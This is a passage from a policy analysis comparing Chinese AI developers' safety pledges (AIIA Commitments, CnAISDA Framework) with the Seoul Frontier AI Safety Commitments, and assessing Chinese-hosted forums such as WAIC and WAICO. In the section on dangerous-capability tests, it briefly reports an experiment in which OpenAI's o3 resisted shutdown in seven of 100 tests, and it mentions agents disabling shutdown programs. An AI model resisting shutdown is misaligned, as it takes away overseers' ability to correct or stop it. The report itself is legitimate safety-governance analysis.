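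The size of the gap depends on which companies are counted, but the AIIA's share is at least twice Seoul's in both of these alternatives. Of the five developers from WAIC, 2 (40%) signed the Seoul commitments and 4 (80%) signed the AIIA's. Adding 01.AI to the eight gives 3 of 9 (33%) for Seoul and 8 of 9 (89%) for the AIIA.

A share also treats every developer as equally important, which hides the most serious absence, Moonshot's. Moonshot makes the highest-scoring Chinese model and is the Chinese company closest to the American frontier, but it is not among the published signatories in any of these forums, including the Seoul list and the AIIA's. It may be one of the 13 companies behind the AIIA's agent commitments, or one of the unnamed signatories of the data pact.

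The four large internet companies appear in both of the last two columns, which cover the agent pledges. None of the four younger, more specialised developers is among the published names. In Seoul, by contrast, two of the younger developers signed and none of the large companies did.

Some of the younger developers may have signed but not been named in the press, especially in the case of the data pact, where most of the 31 signatories are unidentified. If they didn't sign, the most likely reason is the subject matter. Alibaba and Tencent run platforms full of personal data and want agents that can work across them, while a company that mainly trains models has less at stake. A Chinese host backed by a ministry evidently doesn't attract every developer to every pledge.

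### Explanations for the gap

Five companies out of eight is a large difference. Some of the possible explanations for it fit the dates and names better than others.

The Seoul organisers may have approached Chinese companies too late, or approached only some of them. Few people outside China had heard of DeepSeek in the spring of 2024, and nobody may have thought to ask it. To compare the two hosts properly, we would need to know how many developers each invited. If the Seoul organisers had approached only four of the eight, for example, Zhipu's signature in May 2024 would be a success rate of 25% instead of 12.5%. We also don't know which developers the AIIA invited, and Moonshot may not have been one of them.

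A late invitation better explains why companies did not sign in May 2024 than why they did not sign later, since Britain was still adding names in February 2025. MiniMax may have needed the extra time. Alibaba and Tencent presumably did not, because they have far more staff to review the two-page text.

Chinese developers may have become more willing to make safety promises in general during 2024, but that can't explain why more of them signed with the AIIA than signed the Seoul Commitments. If timing were the reason, the same companies should have been about as willing to sign the Seoul Commitments by then. Seven of the eight had signed with the AIIA by the end of December, but only two were on the Seoul list in February, when both lists were available. The 22 months since are harder to interpret, because Britain may have stopped looking for signatures.

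The difference in wording is still a possible explanation after these tests. The AIIA Commitments use "realistic" risk baselines in place of Seoul's red lines. A company that objected to red lines but did not care who hosted the pledge would have signed the AIIA Commitments and not Seoul's, as Alibaba and Tencent did. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI did accept the stricter Seoul text, but a start-up may gain more than Alibaba does from appearing on a list beside Google and OpenAI.

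Ministry backing also remains a possible explanation for why companies sign, and the later pledges make its effect harder to separate from that of a Chinese host. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has had a part in every Chinese-hosted text since 2024. Besides its work for the AIIA, it led the CnAISDA Framework and the Wuzhen convention and sent its chief engineer to explain the data pact. There is no example of a Chinese host asking for signatures without CAICT's involvement. If the large companies ignored such a request, that would be good evidence that they care about official approval and not the host's nationality.

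The order of the pledges may also have mattered. A company that had signed with the AIIA in December 2024 had less to gain from making similar promises in a British document two months later. The AIIA text gives "earning the trust of the global community" as a reason for self-discipline, so its signatories could hope for some foreign goodwill without signing anything foreign. If so, the AIIA benefited from reaching five of the companies first, and an earlier, better-prepared approach from Seoul might have persuaded some of them to sign. The order can't be the full explanation, since MiniMax and 01.AI chose to sign a second pledge.

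### The three companies that signed in both places

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI made safety commitments through a forum that Britain co-hosted. This disproves the strong form of the claim about hosts, which is that Chinese developers will not make such commitments through a forum led by the United States or Britain. Chinese developers might still respond differently to an American host, since none of the pledges in the table had one.

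Signing in Seoul also did not keep Zhipu off the AIIA's list seven months later, where it appeared along with companies that had not signed in Seoul. This doesn't rule out private complaints from officials, but its inclusion would have reassured any company that feared exclusion from ministry-backed initiatives.

The investors in these companies are another reason to doubt that signing British-hosted commitments carried much political risk. According to MLex, Tencent and companies in the Alibaba group have backed both Zhipu and MiniMax. Neither Tencent nor Alibaba signed the Seoul Commitments, but start-ups they had invested in did. The investors may have had no say in the decision, but if they had seen a serious political risk, they would have had reason to object, particularly in February 2025, when MiniMax could have pointed to its AIIA signature instead of also signing the Seoul Commitments.

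A weaker claim, that a Chinese host makes some developers more likely to sign, is consistent with all of this. It would have to account for the five companies that signed only in China, which include three of the country's largest internet companies. These five could have stayed off the Seoul list because of the host, the red lines, the lack of encouragement from a ministry, or the feeling that they had already signed something similar.

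## How the Seoul promises were rewritten in Chinese-led pledges

Under the Seoul Commitments, a developer promises to stop developing or deploying a model if it cannot keep the risks within limits it has set. Neither the AIIA Commitments nor the CnAISDA Framework contains that promise. They keep much of the rest of the Seoul Commitments, make some of it firmer, and add duties on data, infrastructure and open-source models.

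The Seoul text has eight numbered undertakings and a list of best practices. The AIIA Commitments, which appear in English in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), have six undertakings. The CnAISDA Framework has seven, and its Chinese and English versions do not always match.

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | AIIA Commitments | CnAISDA Framework |
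|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI models in general, with priorities for testing large ones | As AIIA |
| Risk assessment | Across the life cycle, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Risk management across the life cycle | As AIIA |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before a release or update | As AIIA |
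| Red lines | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" risk baselines | As AIIA |
| Promise not to develop or deploy | Yes, if the developer cannot keep risks below the thresholds | None | None |
| Outside evaluation | Consider outside results as appropriate, and explain what part outsiders play, if any | No specific duty, only general "oversight of all stakeholders" | As AIIA |
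| Disclosure | A safety framework, plus capabilities and limits, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets | Safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks, with no stated exceptions | As AIIA |
| Safety teams | Assigned roles and sufficient resources | A designated leader and specialised teams | As AIIA |
| Data security | No separate clause | Protection against poisoned training data; encryption and access controls for operational data | As AIIA |
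| Infrastructure security | Protection of unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Monitoring, penetration tests and incident response | As AIIA |
| Open-source models | No separate clause | "Appropriate" safety measures | As AIIA |
| Frontier research | Research on societal risks | Research on bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | Research, with a focus on misuse in high-risk settings |
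| International cooperation | Work towards sharing information; contribute to best practice and standards | No separate clause | Dialogue, exchange of experience, and training to narrow the gap in access to AI |

### What the Chinese drafters kept

The similarities Singer found are real, but the closest passages in the English versions are paraphrases. Seoul signatories promise to report a model's "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", while AIIA signatories promise clear information about its "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". Both groups also promise to use AI to help with major social problems.

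Most of these parallels come from Seoul's list of best practices, which a company can usually follow without giving up a product. Fewer come from the numbered undertakings, which include the thresholds. The AIIA Commitments keep their provisions on managing risk across a model's life and assigning responsibility for safety.

Some duties became more specific. An AIIA signatory must designate a leader for safety, whereas a Seoul signatory need only assign roles and provide enough resources. The AIIA promise to test models also covers updates, which can give a model new abilities. The AIIA's disclosure clause has no exception for commercial secrets, though a company may not need one if it decides for itself how much to disclose.

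The AIIA's testing clause gives priority to a large model's general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to its performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. A developer could check whether its model gives sound medical advice but never whether it helps someone grow a dangerous virus, and still comply. Singer therefore goes too far in listing red-teaming for severe threats among the things the two texts share.

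### Data, infrastructure and open-source models

Singer is right that the AIIA Commitments cover data and infrastructure more fully. Signatories promise to detect data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data. They also promise to encrypt operational data, run regular penetration tests, and plan who will respond to a security incident.

Model weights, the main thing Seoul signatories promise to secure, do not appear in either Chinese text, though the AIIA clause on "business secrets" might cover them by implication. CAICT, which drafted the AIIA Commitments, knew that attackers could steal weights. It warned of this in *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on managing AI risk published the same month as the Commitments, and advised companies to encrypt their weights. One possible reason for the omission is that many Chinese developers publish their weights anyway,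 although even they have to protect a model until they release it.

The AIIA pledge adds a clause on open-source models, in which signatories promise "appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects. The Seoul text has no separate rule for publishing model weights, though Seoul signatories such as Meta publish them too. The AIIA wording could mean removing hazardous material from the training data, giving a few outside testers early access, or merely putting a warning in the licence. The clause addresses the right problem for Chinese developers but lets each company decide how much to do about it.

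The Chinese pledge's longer list of security duties may not cost companies more to meet, because cloud companies already encrypt customers' data to keep those customers, and Chinese law already imposes security duties. The AIIA Commitments omit Seoul's promise to help users recognise AI-generated audio and video, but CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a later report on AI safety governance, lists labelling such content among the steps a company takes to comply with the rules.

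The drafters also dropped Seoul's promise to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. Neither Chinese text gives outside evaluators a defined role, though the Seoul duty is itself fairly weak. Under Seoul, a company must explain how outside evaluators are involved, but one that used none could comply by disclosing that.

### The missing red lines

The Seoul text uses the word "thresholds", not "red lines". Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, called them red lines in the UK government's press release. In the same release, Zeng Yi described thresholds and risk assessment across a model's life as "the cores" of raising safety. The AIIA Commitments keep the risk assessment but omit the thresholds.

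A Seoul signatory must choose a threshold, explain how it arrived at it, give examples of situations that would pose an intolerable risk, and monitor how close its models come to the threshold. It should also define the threshold so that someone can assess whether a model has breached it. All this belongs in a safety framework that the original signatories promised to publish before the February 2025 summit in Paris.

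The Chinese texts have "realistic" risk baselines instead of Seoul's thresholds. The Chinese version of the CnAISDA Framework calls them 符合实际需求的安全风险基线, or "safety risk baselines that fit actual needs". The needs are presumably the company's own. For example, a baseline could be the rate of false answers that a bank will tolerate from a customer-service chatbot. A developer could choose a baseline as strict as any Seoul threshold, but it has no duty to publish or explain its choice, and neither text specifies what happens when a model exceeds the baseline. Singer found the Seoul and Chinese pledges broadly alike but noted that only Seoul's focuses on red lines. That difference holds for both Chinese versions.

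The drafters cannot have overlooked the idea, because CAICT's December 2024 report described the Seoul signatories as promising to set "risk thresholds" and to pause development and deployment when the risk is too great. Later in the report, CAICT gave companies similar advice, telling them to delay or cancel deployment if a high-priority risk would seriously affect a particular use of AI and they could not reduce it soon. It also advised them to take precautions and then compare the remaining risk with the level they had decided to accept before deciding whether the system was ready.

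That is close to the Seoul procedure, but CAICT's advice concerns whether to deploy a model in a particular setting, not whether to continue developing it, and it rests on a comparison of costs and benefits. The most important difference is that CAICT was willing to recommend holding back a system but did not ask companies to promise publicly that they would.

CAICT continued to nudge the signatories in that direction after they signed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that CAICT asked them to describe their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025. CAICT also encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods, citing OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both documents tie safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. By January 2026, when the AIIA Commitments had 22 signatories, CAICT was advising developers to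 set criteria for frontier risks. As an example, it gave a rule it attributed to OpenAI, that the company deploys only models it rates at medium risk or below.

In the same passage, CAICT discusses "red lines and bottom lines" separately from frontier risks, and illustrates them with Alibaba's compliance rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. A Chinese company could therefore sincerely agree to respect red lines in a joint text and mean only that its chatbot will not break content rules. An organiser who wants a promise about biological weapons or loss of control would have to name those risks and specify when the company must stop.

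CAICT's account of the Seoul Commitments also changed. In the January 2026 report, it summarised them as a promise to complete specified tests before release, without mentioning thresholds or a pause. This summary leaves out the most demanding promise and adds one the companies never made, since the Seoul text does not specify any tests.

### What changed in July 2025

According to CAICT's account of the launch, the CnAISDA Framework added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks to the AIIA Commitments. The first five commitments stayed almost the same, apart from small changes in the English. For example, "safety" often became "security and safety", where the Chinese has only *anquan*.

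In the new seventh commitment, on cooperation, members promise to join international discussions of AI safety and to exchange experience in identifying, assessing and reducing risks. They also promise public education and training, partly to narrow the gap between those who benefit from AI and those who do not. The commitment would support a workshop on testing methods, but it would not oblige a developer to warn foreign counterparts about a dangerous result.

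The change on frontier risks is harder to judge, because the July version adds a commitment to prevent misuse but no longer covers loss of control. In the AIIA version, signatories promise research into "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and in robots that use AI, as well as into bias and discrimination. The July version replaces all of this with a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios".

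AI Frontiers describes the result as putting marginally more emphasis on frontier risks. That description is fair for misuse but too generous for loss of control. CnAISDA's founding document, which AI Frontiers quotes, called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. CnAISDA could have used that language to restore something like Seoul's red lines, and it is odd that it did not.

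The two language versions also differ in whose trust the companies hope to gain through self-discipline. The English version refers to the trust of "the international community", while the Chinese refers to 社会信任, the trust of society. CnAISDA seems to have adapted the English preamble for foreign readers, though the duties that follow are much the same in both languages.

### If a model passes a dangerous-capability test

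In an example with invented numbers, a developer asks an unreleased model 100 questions about the steps where novices usually fail when making a dangerous pathogen. The model answers 60 correctly. After the developer trains it to refuse such requests and adds a filter, users can get only 10 correct answers.

Under the Seoul Commitments, the developer should already have a threshold. For example, it may have decided that risk becomes intolerable if users can get 50 correct answers. The unprotected model exceeds that limit, so the developer must follow the procedure it set in advance. It can offer the model through its own servers, where the safeguards keep the figure at 10. If it publishes the weights, people can remove the safeguards and the figure may return to about 60, so it must keep the weights private or find a protection that survives release. If nothing brings the risk below the threshold,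 it has promised not to deploy the model, and in the extreme not to develop it. It should also give trusted bodies, such as its home government, the details that are too dangerous to publish.

The developer could have avoided this by setting the threshold at 90. The Seoul text gives nobody the power to reject that number, but the developer would have to publish its reasoning, which others could then criticise.

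An AIIA signatory would have had no specific duty to run the pathogen test. After seeing the result, it should apply its own risk-management process, take "appropriate" measures if it publishes the weights, and inform the public of potential risks. It might release the model with refusals that anyone can remove and a warning in the documentation. A critic could argue that the only appropriate measure for such a model is to withhold its weights. The company could answer that its baseline fits its actual needs, and the text would not settle the dispute.

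The critic has a better argument under the CnAISDA Framework, since making a pathogen is surely a high-risk scenario and publishing weights with removable safeguards does little to prevent misuse. But the Chinese verb translated as "prevent" is 防范, which is closer to "guard against". A company that took some precautions could claim to have kept its promise even if they failed, and it still has no stated duty to stop.

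The order changes if the test concerns loss of control, such as an agent disabling the program meant to shut it down. A Seoul signatory whose thresholds cover this behaviour would follow the same steps as before. An AIIA signatory has at least promised to study uncontrollable elements in agents and share its findings. Under the CnAISDA Framework, only the general duties on testing and risk management apply, because the clause on frontier risks now covers only misuse. CAICT was still interested in the problem, and its January 2026 report cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in seven of 100 tests.

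### Same duties or cheaper ones

People who favour Chinese-hosted forums could read this history as evidence that Chinese companies accept much the same duties once a Chinese body has written them. The clauses on red-teaming, safety teams and disclosure support this reading, as do the additions. If CAICT had wanted only a text that everyone would readily sign, it would have had no need to include open-source models, the main products of several of the companies it was asking.

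The other reading is that CAICT won its signatures by removing the duty that could cost a company most. A safety team is a modest, predictable expense, but withholding a finished model could cost a developer everything it spent on training and let a rival take the market. The threshold, the duty to explain it and the promise to stop were all removed, while the cheaper duties remained.

One objection to this second reading is that the Seoul promise may not demand much of companies either, since they choose their own thresholds, so dropping it would have spared the signatories little. But a company with a very lax threshold would have to defend it in public, and one with a strict threshold might someday have to obey it. The AIIA Commitments free a company from both problems.

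The texts therefore support the claim about local authorship for ordinary safety work, but not for red lines, which no Chinese-led version has asked companies to accept. They also cannot show why any particular company signed. Zhipu accepted the stricter wording at the Seoul summit and two other Chinese companies did so later, so it was possible for a Chinese developer to sign, and some of the others might have done so if CAICT had asked. CAICT could find out by adding an eighth commitment based on its own 2024 advice rather than foreign wording. That advice was to delay or cancel deployment when a company cannot reduce a serious risk.

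## What Chinese-hosted bodies can offer

If CAICT asked companies to promise to hold back a dangerous model, it could collect the signatures through the AIIA, as it did in 2024. But the AIIA is a domestic industry group, and Chinese companies have more reason to accept a red line if their American rivals accept it too. To get American companies to accept one, CAICT would need a forum with some standing abroad. WAIC, CnAISDA and WAICO all deal with foreigners in some way, and the Action Plan is the Chinese government's statement of what it wants from international AI governance. None of the four has a public list of companies that have made safety commitments.

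| | WAIC | Action Plan | CnAISDA | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Shanghai's government, with national backing | The Chinese government issued it | Chinese research institutions, centred on Tsinghua University | A Council of member states, served by a Secretariat |
| Who may join | No membership; governments, companies and researchers attend | Nobody joins | Chinese institutions | Any state |
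| Can a company sign anything? | Only if another body brings a text | No | It has a text for companies, but no public list of signatories | No |
| Follow-up | A new conference every July | None of its own | CAICT has promised disclosure and testing | Not yet operating fully |
| Foreign participation | Representatives of 102 countries and international organisations in 2026 | Addressed to all countries | Contact with foreign institutes | 37 countries besides China |

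### The World AI Conference

Shanghai's city government launched WAIC in 2018, a year after Beijing published its first national AI strategy. According to *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026), city officials told reporters that the State Council (China's cabinet) and MIIT backed the conference. The conference began as local industrial policy. Shanghai's AI plan for 2019 to 2021 listed it among the platforms that would bring talent and money to the city.

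The conference later took on a diplomatic role. The 2024 conference issued a Shanghai Declaration on developing and governing AI, and the 2025 one produced the Action Plan. In 2026, governments signed the WAICO treaty in Shanghai the day before the conference opened. Xi, who had only sent a letter to the first WAIC, gave the opening speech. The organisers reported an online audience of 253 million in 2020 and more than 2 billion in 2024, though they were presumably counting views rather than people.

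The Shanghai government counted 1,568 experts at the 2026 conference, including 432 foreign speakers. Wu (2026), in *World AI Conference*, reported more than 140 forums over the four days, many of them on governance. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short commentaries by China specialists, Samm Sacks of the American think tank New America writes that companies showed their products in a crowded exhibition hall while officials and academics spoke in a separate building across the street. Moonshot, which is on no published list of signatories, had a fairly bare booth where visitors could win free use of its models by following it on social media.

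The smaller sessions Sacks attended were mostly about governing AI agents. Speakers asked whether an agent should have legal status and liability, whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from manufacture to disposal, and how agents from different countries should interact. A developer could take part in all of these discussions without addressing when it should stop training a model.

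WAIC has no members and no standing pledge. Thome refers to "signatories" of the Shanghai Declaration but doesn't name any. A company that wanted to make a safety commitment at WAIC would need another body to provide the text, as CnAISDA did in 2025. The organisers could set a useful deadline by asking signatories to report back every July, but someone else would have to review the reports.

China's other big technology conference, the World Internet Conference, has one advantage over WAIC in that it has also been an international organisation that companies can join since 2022. The CAC, the internet regulator, started it in Wuzhen in 2014 with Zhejiang province, and the November 2026 convention on agents came out of one of its forums. But the CAC's main concern is content, so a foreign developer might well worry that a safety promise made to the regulator would turn into a promise about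 censorship. WAIC carries less of that risk because Shanghai and MIIT want to promote the industry, although the CAC also uses WAIC and released its initiative on agents there in July.

### American attendance

In 2019 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, debated Elon Musk on the WAIC stage. Thome's list of later speakers includes Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. At the 2025 conference Hinton backed an international consortium to deal with emerging risks, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

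Most of these visitors could not have signed anything on behalf of a frontier developer. Schmidt and Hinton had both left Google before 2025. Musk's xAI was the only major American lab to send employees that year, according to WIRED.

None of the Western technologists and former officials on Thome's list came to the 2026 conference. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that few major American technology companies appeared. Neither Thome nor TNW mentions an American frontier developer attending, though one could have sent staff without announcing it.

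It was also a bad time for an American company to be seen in Shanghai. Moonshot had released its Kimi K3 model on the eve of the conference, which Sacks says set off a firestorm among American policymakers. The DigiChina collection mentions tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures against frontier models, and American labs that kept stressing the risks of China's rise in AI.

The main difficulty with WAIC is that a Chinese host may well lower the political risk of signing for Alibaba but raises it for OpenAI or Google, whose own government may question their participation. If they stay away, a Chinese signatory has to expect its strongest rivals not to make the same promise. WAIC therefore looks more useful for a pledge that Chinese companies would find worthwhile even if those rivals didn't sign, such as one on testing, than for a red line that could require them to give up a product.

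### Xi's speech in July 2026

According to Sacks, Chinese companies interpret leaders' speeches at WAIC as policy guidance and may benefit from following it. Xi's speech on 17 July offered more guidance on safety than most.

Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" (失控) over AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, says this was his first known reference to that risk for AI in particular. In January he had raised it at a closed Politburo meeting, but about future technologies in general. He also distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which Arcesati thinks could reflect concern about flaws in the models themselves as well as in how people use them. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that Xi gave these risks a prominent place and called for an early warning system. She says Chinese leaders used to put safety near the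 end of a speech or mention it dutifully in a list of other topics.

Xi's speech removes one excuse for leaving loss of control out of a Chinese pledge. CnAISDA dropped the subject when it restated the AIIA Commitments in July 2025. A cautious drafter might then have thought it too close to foreign arguments about superintelligence, but a drafter in 2027 could cite the speech to justify including it.

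The meaning of the phrase in such a text is less certain. "Controllability" has been a stock term in Chinese AI policy for years, and officials have used it to refer to political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati also points to an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, in which human control seems to include preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. She does not think the speech shows that Chinese leaders share the international safety community's worries about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

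Xi also reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China finds this notable because of recent speculation that Chinese companies would soon have to stop releasing open models, both to earn enough to pay for training larger models and because more powerful ones are riskier to release. She concludes that Beijing isn't ready to give up the influence it gains when other countries build on Chinese models. A pledge requiring companies to keep some weights private would therefore conflict with a policy Xi had just publicly endorsed, so organisers would probably need to limit it to a few extreme cases.

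Schaefer still expects regulation to tighten. Xi called for new AI laws, technical monitoring of risks and an emergency response system. She thinks the most likely early results are more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. If she is right, a company that has already promised such tests would give up little. Lu is more cautious because, at the time of the speech, China still aimed most of its rules at AI applications and required little of the underlying models.

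### The Action Plan

The Chinese government published the Action Plan on 26 July 2025, the day WAIC opened. Thome describes its 13 points as running from building AI infrastructure to setting norms for AI use. In the point on safety, the government calls for timely risk assessments, different levels of oversight for different risks, a testing system, and exchanges of information about threats and emergencies. It also wants better protection of training data, more research on making models transparent, and ways to trace AI services to their source.

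Most of this would be compatible with the AIIA Commitments. The plan has no equivalent of the Seoul thresholds and doesn't specify when a developer should stop.

The plan presents the United Nations throughout as the main channel for governing AI. It supports the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, and the UN's dialogue and scientific panel on AI. A government that follows the plan would therefore take its proposals to the UN, even though the plan came out in Shanghai.

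The plan invites companies, among many others, to cooperate, but they cannot sign it. It has no list of supporters, no procedure for joining and no reporting deadline. More plans and papers have followed. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), written for a forum at WAIC 2026, covers developments since the plan. At the same conference, China's main economic planning agency issued the AI Development Cooperation Action Plan, which refers to "contributing global public scientific goods to the Global South", as quoted by Johanna Costigan of DigiChina.

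An organiser could still cite the 2025 plan's wording in a commitment to test models and share information about threats. A Chinese company could then present its signature as support for national policy.

### CnAISDA

CnAISDA is the Chinese body closest to the people who work on severe AI risks abroad. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the British and American governments' decision in November 2023 to set up AI safety institutes persuaded several Chinese experts that China needed a counterpart. In the second half of 2024, groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become it, and some put up websites claiming the role. CnAISDA appeared in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose a winner.

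The members are universities, above all Tsinghua; government-backed research centres, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI); and bodies under MIIT. The MIIT bodies include CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, which provides support services to industry associations. The office's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues describe no companies among the members.

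In June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and now has more than 100 employees. The British and American institutes also test models, whereas CnAISDA leaves testing to its members. CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory all evaluate models, and some of their tests check whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals.

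CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. It launched at a side event of the Paris summit, and its website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who has acted as its public champion, says it has government support. Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry gave that support, but suggest the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, as one possibility. This would matter to a company deciding whether to sign, because a request carries more weight when an identifiable ministry is behind it.

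At its launch, CnAISDA circulated a text that was bolder than the pledge it later presented to companies. The text proposed that the world track the most advanced AI systems and be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". It also called for scientific agreement on red lines. The English version includes "early warning thresholds" for catastrophic risks, while the Chinese version includes only early warning (预警). This makes it a little less surprising that CnAISDA left thresholds out of its pledge five months later.

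China was not among the founding members when the United States convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. People often describe this as exclusion, which is plausible given relations between the two governments, but China also had no national institute to send. CnAISDA has since removed that second obstacle. Singer and colleagues doubted that it would find many partners, particularly in Washington, where politicians had proposed limits on AI research with China. BAAI is also on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which American exports are restricted. The listing doesn't prohibit an American company from signing a public promise, but the company's lawyers would want to look closely at any follow-up that involved sending models or testing software to CnAISDA's members. The China Center for Information Industry Development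 could also worry them, because part of it serves the military industry.

Other countries had been more willing to engage with Chinese organisations. Britain's institute had contacted some, and Singapore had worked with BAAI on red-teaming. Both were technical cooperation between institutes, and neither involved asking companies for commitments.

CnAISDA presented its framework for companies at WAIC 2025, but it does not seem to have presented a new pledge or a list of signatories at WAIC 2026, when attention went to an organisation of governments.

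### WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation when he opened WAIC in 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Less than a year later, on 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed the treaty that founded it. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos among them. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, joined in the following weeks, and by November the Chinese Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members.

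WAICO is independent of the United Nations. Its members accept the principles of the UN Charter, and one of its three priorities is to help the UN play a larger part in governing AI, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, lent WAICO some prestige by attending the signing and then speaking at WAIC, where he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023.

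The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has a Council of member states that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Two of its priorities are to spread AI skills and technology to developing countries, and to match countries that want AI with those that can supply it. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Safe and trustworthy AI is among WAICO's general aims, but neither SESEC nor the RCC mentions a power to inspect or penalise developers.

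Companies have no formal place in this structure. They cannot join, and SESEC says the Council may grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations. But the Council can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, one of which could consult developers or draft a pledge for them. In 2025 a Chinese official, Ma Zhaoxu, said the organisation would begin with technical and ethical guidelines, which might be a starting point for that work.

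So far, WAICO offers little basis for AI safety commitments. China's legislature approved the treaty on 6 November 2026, and Xinhua published the decision in full. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it. Xinhua reported that Guo still spoke of preparing WAICO and starting its operations, and that he described its focus as practical cooperation and training for the Global South. He did not mention commitments from companies.

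Even a finished WAICO would cover few frontier developers. China is the only member with companies near the top of the rankings, so a safety rule for all members would reach much the same developers as a Chinese domestic rule. The other members are more important as customers. If Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya agreed to buy AI services only from companies that had published their safety tests, Alibaba and DeepSeek would have a commercial reason to publish them, and so would any American company that wanted those contracts. Nobody has proposed this, and governments that joined to get cheaper access to AI may be reluctant to put conditions on it.

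### Openness and its limits

Chinese officials present WAICO as open to everyone. Ma said any willing government could join, and Guo repeated the invitation in November. SESEC cites an estimate from a Chinese centre for scientific exchange that the first 37 members contain nearly half of the world's land and people. China can also offer them practical benefits. In his WAIC speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, and Chinese open-weight models cost far less to use than the best American ones.

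Most advanced economies have stayed out of WAICO. SESEC's list of 37 members includes no G7 country, no member of the European Union and none of the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. Schaefer calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI. She thinks China's offer to developing countries is more attractive than most, but says its earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology were not especially successful. In July she wanted to see a broader range of countries sign before concluding that WAICO was gaining ground. The eight that joined soon afterwards were Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, none of which has a leading AI company.

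Costigan doubts that China would put its promises of diversity and equality ahead of its own political preferences. For example, Taiwan is developing a language model trained on its own government data and minority languages, partly to depend less on Chinese models. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that work, even though it says AI should respect different cultures. SESEC is concerned that members with little technical capacity may simply adopt Chinese standards.

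WAICO is headquartered in Shanghai and began as a Chinese government proposal, so it is not a neutral forum. It can still be useful, and countries that cannot afford their own frontier models have good reason to want training and cheap software. But an American company that would not sign a pledge at WAIC has no obvious reason to sign one through WAICO.

WAICO could become more acceptable to outsiders if its members chose a director from outside China, shared the costs widely and gave China no special say over the agenda. SESEC reported after the signing that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance, so these choices may remain open.

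### The body best placed to take a company's signature

Of these four, CnAISDA could host a company commitment soonest. It already has a text written for developers, and CAICT, one of its members, has asked companies about their safety teams and testing since 2025. Foreign safety researchers also know people at CnAISDA. Companies could make the commitment at WAIC, most obviously in July 2027.

CnAISDA would first need named signatories for its framework. It could invite Moonshot and the 22 companies that had signed the AIIA Commitments by January 2026 to endorse the framework publicly. An organiser would learn something from each refusal that no one could learn from the unsigned version of July 2025.

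It would also need a small permanent staff to receive the companies' reports, notice when one is missing and answer questions from abroad. Two dozen companies would not generate enough paperwork to justify an institute on the British scale. CAICT could lend staff quickly, but it also works for the ministry that promotes these companies, so foreign readers might prefer that Tsinghua or another university handle the reports.

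The text of the commitments needs more work than their administration. It would currently commit companies to testing and general risk management, but it sets no point at which they have to stop. CnAISDA's launch document and Xi's speech both contain Chinese wording on severe risks that the drafters could use to add a rule on withholding dangerous models without copying the Seoul text. They would have to write the Chinese and English versions together, since a threshold that exists only in English would not bind anyone in Beijing.

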